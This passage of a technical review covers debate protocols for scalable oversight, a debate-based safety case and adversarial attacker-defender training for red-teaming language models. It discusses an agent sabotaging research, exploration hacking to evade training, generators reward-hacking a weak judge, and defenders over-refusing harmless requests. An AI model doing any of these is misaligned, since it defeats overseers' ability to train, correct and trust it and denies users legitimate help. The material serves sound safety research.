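Other researchers design the acceptance rule instead of training it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a person questions a model and accepts its claim only when enough checks have passed, with the threshold fixed in advance. The paper bounds the chance of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the model replies. The bound requires known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly.

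One example is a conference schedule that the model says has no conflicts. The organiser checks requirements picked at random. If a bad schedule breaks a quarter of its requirements, 11 checks leave about a 4% chance of accepting it. If it breaks only one of a hundred requirements, getting that chance below 5% takes 299 random checks, so it would be better to check all hundred. Extra checks also make it more likely that a true claim is rejected. Someone who wrongly fails a good item 2% of the time will reject a perfect schedule about one time in five over 11 checks.

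Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, run into the same difficulty with tasks that depend on many human judgements, such as whether each passage of a long contract is correct. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof of this kind works for every such task. If the result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues construct single-prover proofs for tasks whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. A false result then requires many errors, which spot checks can find. They also cover cases where the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern, though human judgements may well not follow one.

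Debate adds a second AI system to try to get around this limit. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover has to commit first. This does not conflict with the results above because the follower is the rival system, not the party that makes the final check.

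## Debate: why the guarantee needs the prover to commit first

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so the game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, training both debaters to win should make them honest, and the developer can then use their answers without running a debate each time.

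In one example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each reply narrows the dispute to a single point, so the judge never has to weigh up beaches, flights and weather.

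### What replies add

To make this precise, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a procedure *H* that runs quickly. On its own, *H* can settle only questions that it can work out quickly. If one debater may show it a statement *x*, it can also settle any question *q* whose answer has a proof that is quick to check. If an opponent may then reply with *y*, it can settle questions of the form

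there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

This means the first debater has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins a game of Go under perfect play, with a limit on the number of moves. A judge who knows only the rules could find out by watching two perfect players.

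*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge doesn't need to read much either. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with about a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to find the disputed gate and 3 to check it. Letting the other debater start changes this number by at most one bit.

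These results are about the order of messages. The order of commitment makes no difference in this theory, because whichever debater is right has a strategy that beats every possible opponent, even if it publishes the whole strategy in advance. But the theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, and the order of commitment does matter when their computing power is limited.

### Speaking in turn or at the same time

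Irving and colleagues tried a small version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network, trained beforehand and then left unchanged, that received only six pixels, which the two debaters took turns revealing. When the six pixels were random, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

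Speaking second helped the honest debater a little when the liar had to name a false digit at the start. In those games, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when the liar opened and 87.4% when the honest debater did. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time, and the advantage of speaking second grew from 3 to 14 percentage points. Naming a digit committed the liar only to one statement in one game, and the liar could still choose every pixel in response to play so far.

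When the debaters are language models, researchers can have them write at the same time, so that each sees only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, compared this format with taking turns on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with four models debating and a weaker model judging. When the debaters took turns, the second had a significant advantage. The researchers could not swap the two arguments in those transcripts without making them incoherent, so part of the advantage may have come from position on the page rather than from having the last word. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment that used simultaneous turns to avoid this bias.

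*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) made an earlier comparison and found that the choice between the two formats had little effect. The results are compatible because, if the debater with the right answer speaks second half the time, a bias towards the second speaker favours the right answer in half the debates and the wrong answer in the rest, and average accuracy may barely change.

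There is also little evidence that extra replies help language model judges as the theory suggests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), such judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got significantly worse after that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges did as well with one turn, which leaves no room for rebuttal, as with two. Even with one turn, judges were more accurate when the models had trained against an opponent than when they had trained to persuade a judge alone. The judge saw the same format in both cases, so the benefit must have come from training. None of these experiments varied which debater committed to its weights first.

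### Flaws that nobody can find

Debaters with limited computing power face what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call the obfuscated arguments problem. In debates they ran between people, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no clue to where it was.

Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime and supports this with two claims, that it has no factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but can't tell which. Whichever half the debate turns to, the dishonest debater can split it again. After enough splits, the judge checks one small range and almost certainly finds no factor there. To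 win, the honest debater would have to factor the number, even though both debaters know that the original claim is false.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is hard. But they found they could build the same kind of argument for all the physics questions they had been studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones. Rejecting every long argument that a single mistake would invalidate doesn't solve the problem, because it would also reject many honest arguments.

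One response is to make the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, under this protocol, the debater arguing for the right answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing power. But this gives up debate's main attraction, that two debaters could settle a huge argument while spelling out only a small part of it.

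### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, published in June 2025 and revised in July 2026, keeps that attraction by giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover makes arguments, and the estimator only gives probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no with that probability and pays the prover a small amount if the draw matches its answer.
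2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims. It also calls the estimator's probability for the claim too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. The protocol draws answers from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim.
4. If the prover called the earlier probability too low, it receives the implied answer (1 for true, 0 for false) minus that probability. If it called the probability too high, it receives the negative of this. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
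5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the implied answer.

Suppose the claim is true but the estimator gives it only 40%, and the prover calls this too low. If the estimator then gives subclaim probabilities that imply 90%, the prover gains 0.5 on average, multiplied by the stake for that round. If the estimator stays consistent with its 40%, at least one of its subclaim probabilities must be wrong. The prover picks the one furthest from the truth and continues until the estimator contradicts itself or a person settles the matter. Because the stakes rise, the gain in the final round outweighs anything the prover has lost so far.

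Now suppose that the claim is false and the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can reply that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives the claim a probability of zero, which matches the estimator's earlier answer, and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and calls 90% too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so it gains nothing on average. With RSA-2048, the estimator would no longer have to find a factor, but only assign probabilities sensibly across the places where one might be.

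### The order is in the quantifiers

The guarantee has two halves. Let *V*(*A*, *B*) be the average payoff of a prover *A* against an estimator *B*, and let *a* be the share of questions that *A* answers correctly. The number *R* depends on the number of rounds and on how delicate the argument is. In simplified form, the revised version proves:

- **Completeness:** there is a prover *A* such that, for every estimator *B*, *V*(*A*, *B*) ≥ 1/*R*.
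- **Soundness:** for every prover *A*, there is an estimator *B* such that *V*(*A*, *B*) ≤ *a*/*R* + *η*.

Here *η* is an error that a larger estimator can make as small as desired. Completeness holds on all but a small share of questions if the prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument.

In the completeness half, the honest prover does well against every estimator, so the order of moves doesn't matter. In the soundness half, each prover gets its own estimator, which the proof builds by running that prover repeatedly. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. It then looks for a test this prover could use to tell the estimates from the truth, corrects the estimates accordingly, and repeats. After a limited number of corrections, the prover has no such test left. This prover can't exploit any remaining errors in the estimates,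 but another prover might, so the prover has to commit before the estimator is chosen.

The proof doesn't show how to find this estimator in practice, because each correction requires knowing the right answers. The paper describes the estimator's computing needs as comparable to the prover's, but the bound in the revised proof contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

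The two halves together give the equilibrium theorem. Suppose the prover leads and gives wrong answers to a share *γ* of questions. The estimator can then hold its payoff to (1 − *γ*)/*R* + *η*, while an honest prover could have had at least (1 − 2*ε*)/*R*, where the 2*ε* allows for questions on which the honest strategy fails. A leader that is close to its best payoff can't be giving up much, so *γ* must be small. With *η* set to *ε*/*R*, and with each player less than *ε*/*R* short of its best payoff,

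*γ* < 2*ε* + *ε* + 2*ε* = 5*ε*.

The prover is therefore right with probability above 1 − 5*ε*, or above 95% if *ε* is 0.01. This is an average over the questions used in training, so a prover that is wrong on 4% of them still meets the 95% bound, even if that 4% contains the questions that matter most.

### Stability and a corrected error

The estimator answers the obfuscated argument by saying that exactly one of its ten subclaims is false. The same answer would also work against an honest argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true. The estimator's probabilities would then be off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim but by 100 on the claim itself. The protocol therefore depends on how far small errors on subclaims can add up.

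In the revised version, an argument is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *e* in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the claim by at most *ρe*. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a *ρ* of 10. An argument that needs only a majority of its subclaims has a *ρ* below 2 if all of them are true, however many there are. The stakes rise by a factor of *ρ* each round, and *R* is the product of one factor of *ρ* for each round and one more for the opening payment.

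Training on a delicate argument therefore takes many debates. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, an opponent that picks subclaims at random would need around 100,000 debates to find a single hidden flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of *ρ*⁵ debates before training gets a useful signal, which is 32 if *ρ* is 2 but 100,000 if *ρ* is 10. Mathematical proofs are the obvious difficult case because every step has to hold, and the paper suggests having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in a proof checker instead.

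The revision corrects an error in the original paper and also changes the stability condition. The 2025 version used the probability of each subclaim given the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims, and required the error in the claim to be less than half the error allowed in the subclaims. The revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim, and by that measure no argument can shrink errors in this way.

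Suppose that 101 pieces of evidence all hold up and that the claim needs a majority of them. An estimator that gives each piece a separate 1% chance of failing still has to rate the claim as almost certain. If it instead gives a 1% chance that all the pieces fail together, it is still off by only 1% on each piece, but it is now off by 1% on the claim as well. Its worst error is to predict that every other piece fails once the first has failed. This error comes up in only one draw in a hundred, so the prover can rarely point it out. The guarantee still holds after the correction, with a slightly weaker bound of 1 − 5*ε* instead of 1 − 4*ε* and a larger estimator.

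### Could the estimator commit first?

An estimator that knew the right answer to every subclaim could commit first and lose nothing, since no prover could find an error in its probabilities. But a real estimator has limits. Suppose a prover's weights contain the factors of some large number, and an estimator fixed beforehand gives a 50% chance that the smallest factor ends in 7. The prover knows that it does, so it gains by calling 50% too low. It could use such gains to make up for wrong answers to the main question. An estimator built after the prover had committed could query the prover and adjust its probability until the prover could gain nothing by calling it too high or too low.

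As with the two logs, having a good reply to each opponent is weaker than having one strategy that works against all of them. The minimax theorem suggests what an estimator would need to commit first. The game is zero-sum, and the paper assumes finitely many strategies for questions of a given length. If, for every random mixture of provers, some estimator could hold the mixture's average payoff to the soundness bound, then a single random mixture of estimators would hold every prover to that bound, and the order of commitment would no longer matter.

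That is an inference from the minimax theorem and not a published result. The soundness proof covers one fixed prover at a time, whereas an estimator facing a mixture of provers would have no information about which one wrote the subclaims. The proof might extend to mixtures, because the number of tests that the estimates must pass does not affect the bound on the estimator's size. But the proof averages over a single distribution of subclaims, and each prover in a mixture produces its own distribution. Even if the extension worked, a developer would have to keep several estimators and secretly pick one for each debate.

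### Why the verifier led before and the prover leads here

In debate, the judge commits first, then the prover, then the estimator. The judge's rules are set before either debater trains, and they define the zero-sum game that the debaters play, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* sets out formally. In the prover-verifier games of Anil and colleagues, the verifier also had to commit first, so the party that makes the final decision commits first in both cases. Their verifier, unlike the judge, learns how to decide while the prover is learning to persuade it.

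The estimator is separate from the verifier, though the two are easily confused because the estimator rates the prover's claims. Its ratings don't decide anything, and it is penalized when they turn out to be inconsistent or wrong.

In the earlier game, a prover that committed first did best by sending nothing informative. The rules of prover-estimator debate remove that incentive. When the estimator plays a best response, the prover can get little more than a reward proportional to how often it is right, so it does best by committing to give correct answers.

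### Training the two debaters

The paper recommends updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so the prover learns only from debates in which the estimator is close to a best response. This makes the prover the leader because it updates more slowly, as with the slower side in the example of the spam filter and the spammers.

In the prover-verifier game, it also mattered whether the slower side's updates accounted for the other side's response. This matters much less in a zero-sum game. An estimator at its best response has already pushed the prover's payoff as low as it can, so a small change in the estimator hardly affects that payoff. The prover can therefore treat the estimator as fixed during each update and still move in roughly the direction a leader would choose.

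Frequent estimator updates might also prevent a cycle that Irving and colleagues worried about. Once both debaters are honest, they get no practice at pointing out lies and may lose the skill, so one of them can start lying again and win for a while. If the estimator trains against each new version of the prover, it has a chance to relearn the skill before lying becomes a winning strategy.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single Google model to play both a generator that solved mathematics problems and a critic that argued against its solutions. A weaker model with frozen weights judged them. Each training batch updated both roles at once, and neither could commit before the other because they shared weights.

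Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the accuracy also lasted, which matters more when nobody has the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training. When the researchers weakened the judge further, a rebuttal by the generator compensated, so extra turns may help in training even though they did little for judges in the earlier experiments.

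This result is encouraging for debate in general but doesn't test the equilibrium theorem, because the critic gave no probabilities and got no extra updates. It also shows the risk the judge takes by committing first. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining some points properly.

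### A safety case that depends on equilibrium

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) examine what a developer would have to show before relying on such training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The developer would have to show that training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, that the agent is mostly honest in any such equilibrium, that it stays mostly honest in use, and that the company can tolerate the remaining mistakes.

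Buhl and colleagues specify that they mean an equilibrium over the models' weights, not over the moves in a single debate. Prover-estimator debate needs the prover to lead in that same sense. The theorem would support the claim that equilibrium brings honesty, but it does not show that training reaches equilibrium, and there is little evidence that it does. Leader-follower games small enough to write out as a table can be solved efficiently, but debates between language models are far larger.

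They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some well-rewarded strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For instance, an estimator might hold back its best objections. Training would then appear to have settled even though the prover was still making errors without being caught.

One check they suggest is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence that the prover was not exploration hacking. The check follows the theorem's order of commitment and most directly tests whether the estimator was already close to a best response. It could miss an estimator that keeps holding back during the extra training, and it doesn't show whether a different prover would have done better.

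In the sketch, the developer also continues debate training while the agent is in use, because new kinds of questions could otherwise make the average from training meaningless. Each update changes the prover, so the estimator has to be updated repeatedly too. The agent must also work in a setting where a few mistakes do little harm. At an error rate of 5%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions could get 50 of them wrong, and Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that those would be the most damaging ones available. Theyardstick of human judgement must also be free of large systematic errors, since a prover could steer debates towards subclaims that people tend to misjudge. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety along these lines.

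## Red teaming: training attacker and defender together or in turn

In automated red teaming, as in debate training, two models improve by competing. An attacker model writes prompts, a defender model answers them, and a judge, usually a third model, scores each answer. The developer wants to release the defender and uses the attacker to find its failures.

The attacker typically starts from a plain request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. It wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every time by refusing everything.

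The prompt always comes before the answer, but the order of commitment depends on how the developer schedules the training:

| Schedule | What each model trains against | Who commits first |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen defender** | The attacker trains against one fixed defender | Defender |
| **Frozen attacker** | The defender trains against one fixed attacker | Attacker |
| **Alternating** | Each trains in turn against a snapshot of the other | Whichever is frozen for that turn |
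| **Simultaneous** | Both update at every step | Neither |

Once the developer releases the defender, the defender has committed first, whatever the training schedule was. This can cause trouble even if training seemed to go well. Suppose the players in the two-log game train in turn, each switching to its best response. The overseer checks log A, the intruder moves to log B, the overseer follows, and so on. Over many turns the overseer checks each log half the time, which is the right mixture. But the developer releases only the last version, which always checks the same log.

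A defender model is in a better position than that overseer, because it sees the prompt before it answers. A single network could in principle answer every prompt correctly, so the game doesn't force it to give up one defence to gain another.

### What refusing guarantees

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles at once. The method is motivated by a theorem about an idealised zero-sum game. In this game, a judge gives −1 to a harmful answer and 0 or more to a safe one, with a bare refusal scoring 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, no prompt can push the defender's expected score below zero.

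To see why, suppose some prompt gave the defender a score below 0 at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so its equilibrium strategy must already hold the defender to a score at least that low. But then the defender could do better by refusing everything, which scores 0, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

Write *V*(*A*, *D*) for the defender's average score when the attacker plays *A* and the defender plays *D*. Liu and colleagues state the objective as

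min over *A* of max over *D* of *V*(*A*, *D*).

If this is read as an order of commitment, the attacker commits first. The defender then needs good answers only to the prompts this attacker sends, and could fail on all others. The theorem covers the other prompts because it assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which the attacker also cannot gain by switching to them.

Releasing a model reverses the order, and the developer's problem becomes

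max over *D* of min over *A* of *V*(*A*, *D*).

A defender that refuses everything never scores below 0, so the defender with the highest worst-case score is guaranteed not to either. However, if even one request has no answer that scores above 0, refusing everything achieves the highest possible worst-case score. A developer who cared only about that score would then have no reason to let the model answer anything, so the average score on harmless requests has to count too.

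The two formulas give the same value if the defender can choose its answer to each prompt independently. It can then combine the best answers into one rule and does no worse by committing to it, even without randomising. Real networks cannot always choose answers independently, because the same weights produce every answer.

Suppose a small network can learn to handle only one of two kinds of prompt. It scores 1 on the kind it has learned and −½ on the other, or it can refuse everything and score 0. If the attacker commits first, its best strategy is to send both kinds equally often, and a network that has learned one kind averages ¼. If the developer releases that network first, an attacker can find out which kind it handles badly and send only that kind, so the network scores −½. The best single network to release is therefore one that refuses everything.

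In their actual training, Liu and colleagues add rewards that are not part of the zero-sum game, such as one for keeping the meaning of the original request. They treat these as limits on the allowed strategies and write that the theorem then applies verbatim. This is not quite right, because the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, and one of the limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. A corrected proof could use a defender that refuses harmful requests and safely answers harmless ones, but it would have to assume that the network can tell the two kinds of request apart, which is much of what the training is meant to achieve.

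### Safe on average or safe every time

Language models usually pick their answers partly at random, so a prompt can have a good expected score and still sometimes produce a harmful answer. A defender that gives an excellent answer (score 1) half the time and a harmful answer (score −1) the other half has an expected score of 0, which satisfies the theorem.

Wen and colleagues rule this out in *MAGIC* by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt scores at least 0, because the defender can always refuse. If the defender ever gave a lower-scoring answer, it could raise its average score by dropping that answer. So at a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every answer the defender might give to any prompt has the highest score for that prompt and is safe.

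Subgame perfection improves on the Nash version only for prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. A Nash equilibrium already requires the best answers to any prompt the attacker does send, so the defender never gives a harmful answer to those. Suppose the attacker always makes a request for which refusing is the best answer, and the defender refuses. On some other prompt, the defender would pick at random between the excellent answer and the harmful one. The attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, since the expected score is 0 either way, and the defender loses nothing because the attacker never sends it. This is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

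A developer would want the stronger guarantee, because after release people can send prompts that the training attacker never used. But the theorem assumes that the defender already has the best answer to every prompt, and proves only that those answers are safe.

### A game that is not zero-sum

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a zero-sum reward lets the attacker win too easily. Gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining, so an attacker could win by making the defender produce it, without finding anything dangerous. In the paper's method, AdvGame, the attacker instead earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. Gibberish still lowers the defender's reward but adds little to the attacker's.

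This change breaks the proof for Nash equilibria, which relies on the attacker switching to any prompt that hurts the defender. In AdvGame, such a prompt may earn the attacker nothing, so the defender can still fail on it at equilibrium. That does little harm if the failure is gibberish, but it would also happen with any real danger that the attacker's reward left out. Wen and colleagues' proof would still hold, because it doesn't use the attacker's payoff.

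AdvGame also penalises both models for moving away from their starting points, which keeps their text readable. Paulus and colleagues show that the game with this penalty has a unique equilibrium, but they prove nothing about safety. The penalty in fact rules out a guarantee for every answer. If *π*₀(*y* | *x*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *r* is the reward, the defender's best strategy gives *y* a probability proportional to

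*π*₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*/*β*),

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. With their value of 0.1, lowering an answer's reward by 1 makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. A harmful answer that the starting model could give therefore becomes rare but never impossible. Self-RedTeam's training includes a weaker penalty of the same type, while MAGIC's has none.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

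A defender can learn only from the attacks it is trained against, so their variety matters. An attacker facing a frozen defender has little incentive to vary its approach, because any attack that works will keep working.

Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a frozen defender. They also had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's.

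But updating the defender may only delay the narrowing. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how far apart an attacker's prompts for the same request were, compared with the untrained attacker's. After 12 updates, the attacker facing a frozen defender kept 50% of the original spread, and the one facing a defender that was also training kept 89%. The second attacker's prompts eventually narrowed too. Tava ran each version only once, so the exact figures could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

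This probably happened because the attacker was rewarded only for success. Attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure, even when the defender had just been updated, so the attacker kept learning to produce attacks similar to those that had worked before.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, saw the same narrowing when they trained both models in turn. Two methods for keeping the attacker's word choice more random did not solve it, probably because an attacker can vary its wording without changing its approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly. *DACE* (2026) adds a reward of that kind to MAGIC's game. It also stores earlier attacks for the defender to practise on, because a defender training against the latest attacks can become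 more vulnerable to old ones.

### Does a learning attacker make a safer defender?

Self-RedTeam made every model it was tested on safer. Liu and colleagues trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. They report that attack success fell by up to 95%, but that figure seems to come from plain harmful requests in a single benchmark, where the rate for one model fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Across nine measures of refusing harmful requests, models that already had safety training improved by an average of 33% to 45%. On WildJailbreak, a harder collection of disguised requests, the attack success rate against the largest model fell from 74.2% to 37.2%.

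A version of that model trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of prompts, still failed on 50.5% of the disguised requests. This comparison favours Self-RedTeam but doesn't show how much the attacker's learning helped, because the fixed set apparently contained only requests that no attacker had rewritten. A fairer test would give both defenders an attacker and let only one of the attackers learn.

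Paulus and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both ran such a test on a defender with 7 billion parameters. These are the attack success rates:

| Method and benchmark | Attacker frozen | Attacker also learning |
|---|---|---|
| **AdvGame, HarmBench** | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| **AdvGame, WildJailbreak** | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| **AdvGame, DAN** | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| **MAGIC, WildJailbreak** | 12.7% | 19.8% |

In AdvGame, letting the attacker learn instead of freezing it made the defender safer, by a wide margin on two of the three benchmarks. In MAGIC, it made the defender less safe on WildJailbreak. The results may differ because AdvGame's frozen attacker had learned only to write prompts in the right format, while MAGIC's had already learned 20 ways of rewriting a request. A skilled frozen attacker may provide most of the training a defender needs.

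MAGIC's learning attacker did help the defender avoid refusing harmless requests. In a test of excessive caution, the defender trained with the full method answered 94.5% of harmless requests, while the one trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2%. Some of the latter's safety came from refusing too much, so attack success alone isn't enough to judge which schedule is better.

The choice of judge mattered more than the attacker in AdvGame. The judge normally picks the better of two answers. When it instead scored each answer separately, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%, although the scores during training had looked better. Generating the training examples with the latest weights, instead of a running average of recent ones, raised it to 49.5%. The running average may also make each model's opponent change more smoothly, which would help prevent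 the kind of chase described for the two logs.

### Alternating or simultaneous

Wen and colleagues' MAGIC switches between training the attacker and the defender every 15 steps, while Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame updates both at every step. On a 7-billion-parameter model, MAGIC cut attack success on WildGuardTest, another set of disguised requests, from 36.5% to 2.3%, and AdvGame cut it from 38.6% to 1.2%. These results can't show which schedule is better, because the two methods also use different rewards, judges and training algorithms.

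Bullwinkel and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by switching either every 10 steps or at every step, with everything else the same. Switching at every step still freezes one model at a time, but it is nearly simultaneous. They repeated each version three times:

| Attack success against the defender | Switch every 10 steps | Switch every step |
|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench** | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 6.0% ± 1.8 |
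| **WildJailbreak** | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 6.6 |
| **DAN** | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| **WildGuardTest** | 1.9% ± 0.6 | 1.9% ± 0.5 |

Longer turns did slightly better on average, but the differences were no larger than the variation between repeats. Either the schedule matters little over this range or three repeats are too few to show its effect. Ten steps may also be too short for either model to approach a best response, in which case both versions are roughly simultaneous.

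The strength of the attacker had a clearer effect. Doubling the attacker's size from 7 to 14 billion parameters cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%. When both models started without prior training in the game, the defender quickly dominated, because turning away weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, and it then had little left to learn from. Training the attacker alone first avoided this.

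Whether an attacker is getting stronger can also depend on the measure. *CHASE* (2026) reports that over three cycles of alternating training, the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then to 76%, while the rating of how convincing its successful attacks were fell from 4.8 to 2.4 out of 5.

### Many defenders at OpenAI

In the largest experiment of this kind, OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, mainly to find prompt injections (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The training used about as much computation as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. GPT-Red can test versions of an attack on the defender and revise them before submitting one, so it searches for a best response within each episode as well as learning between episodes.

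In smaller preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could try out its attacks first, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. Attackers trained against a frozen defender did better against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to settle on one style of attack. Wallace and colleagues mention this result without giving figures.

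When the attacker trained against a single defender, it often settled on one kind of attack, even though the defender was learning too. Adding defenders with different strengths did more to prevent this, since no one attack beat them all. In one run, the attacker faced nine frozen defenders and still learned to tailor its attacks to each. A varied set of fixed opponents can therefore provide some of the variety that a changing opponent would.

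OpenAI trained the final version of GPT-Red against a range of its earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, and then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. As described, GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders GPT-Red learned against. Across generations, this is a slow form of alternating training. An attacker learns to beat the existing models, the next model learns from those attacks, and OpenAI expects that model to help train a stronger attacker.

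In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time in an exercise kept out of training. The exercise reused scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for that competition, but those attacks had been aimed at other models and were not adapted to GPT-5.6. On harder sets, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and types of task left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks. Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors.

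The 4% figure comes from new scenarios, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from the same attacker, GPT-Red. The harder sets are probably a better guide to how well it would resist new kinds of attack, although GPT-Red also wrote many of the attacks in them. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as far from solved.

### How far training is from equilibrium

The theorems apply only at equilibrium, and no published run has been shown to reach one. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other and concluded that the game gradually reaches an equilibrium. But the strongest automated attack they tested, which was not used in training, still succeeded against the finished defender 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0% before training. At the equilibrium in their theorem, it would never succeed. Training had settled only in the sense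 that this attacker and defender had stopped making progress against each other.

A fairer test of equilibrium would be to freeze the defender and keep training attackers against it, as Anil and colleagues did with their verifiers. Even then, training could miss an attack that works.

Even at equilibrium, "safe" would mean only that the judge gave the answer a score of 0 or more. In *MAGIC*, the same judge scored the answers in training and in most of the tests. With that judge, the share of answers judged harmful on unaltered HarmBench requests fell from 25.0% to 1.9%. In a separate test on unaltered HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, it fell from 25.6% to 13.4%. The two judges' results differed much more for the trained model than for the original.

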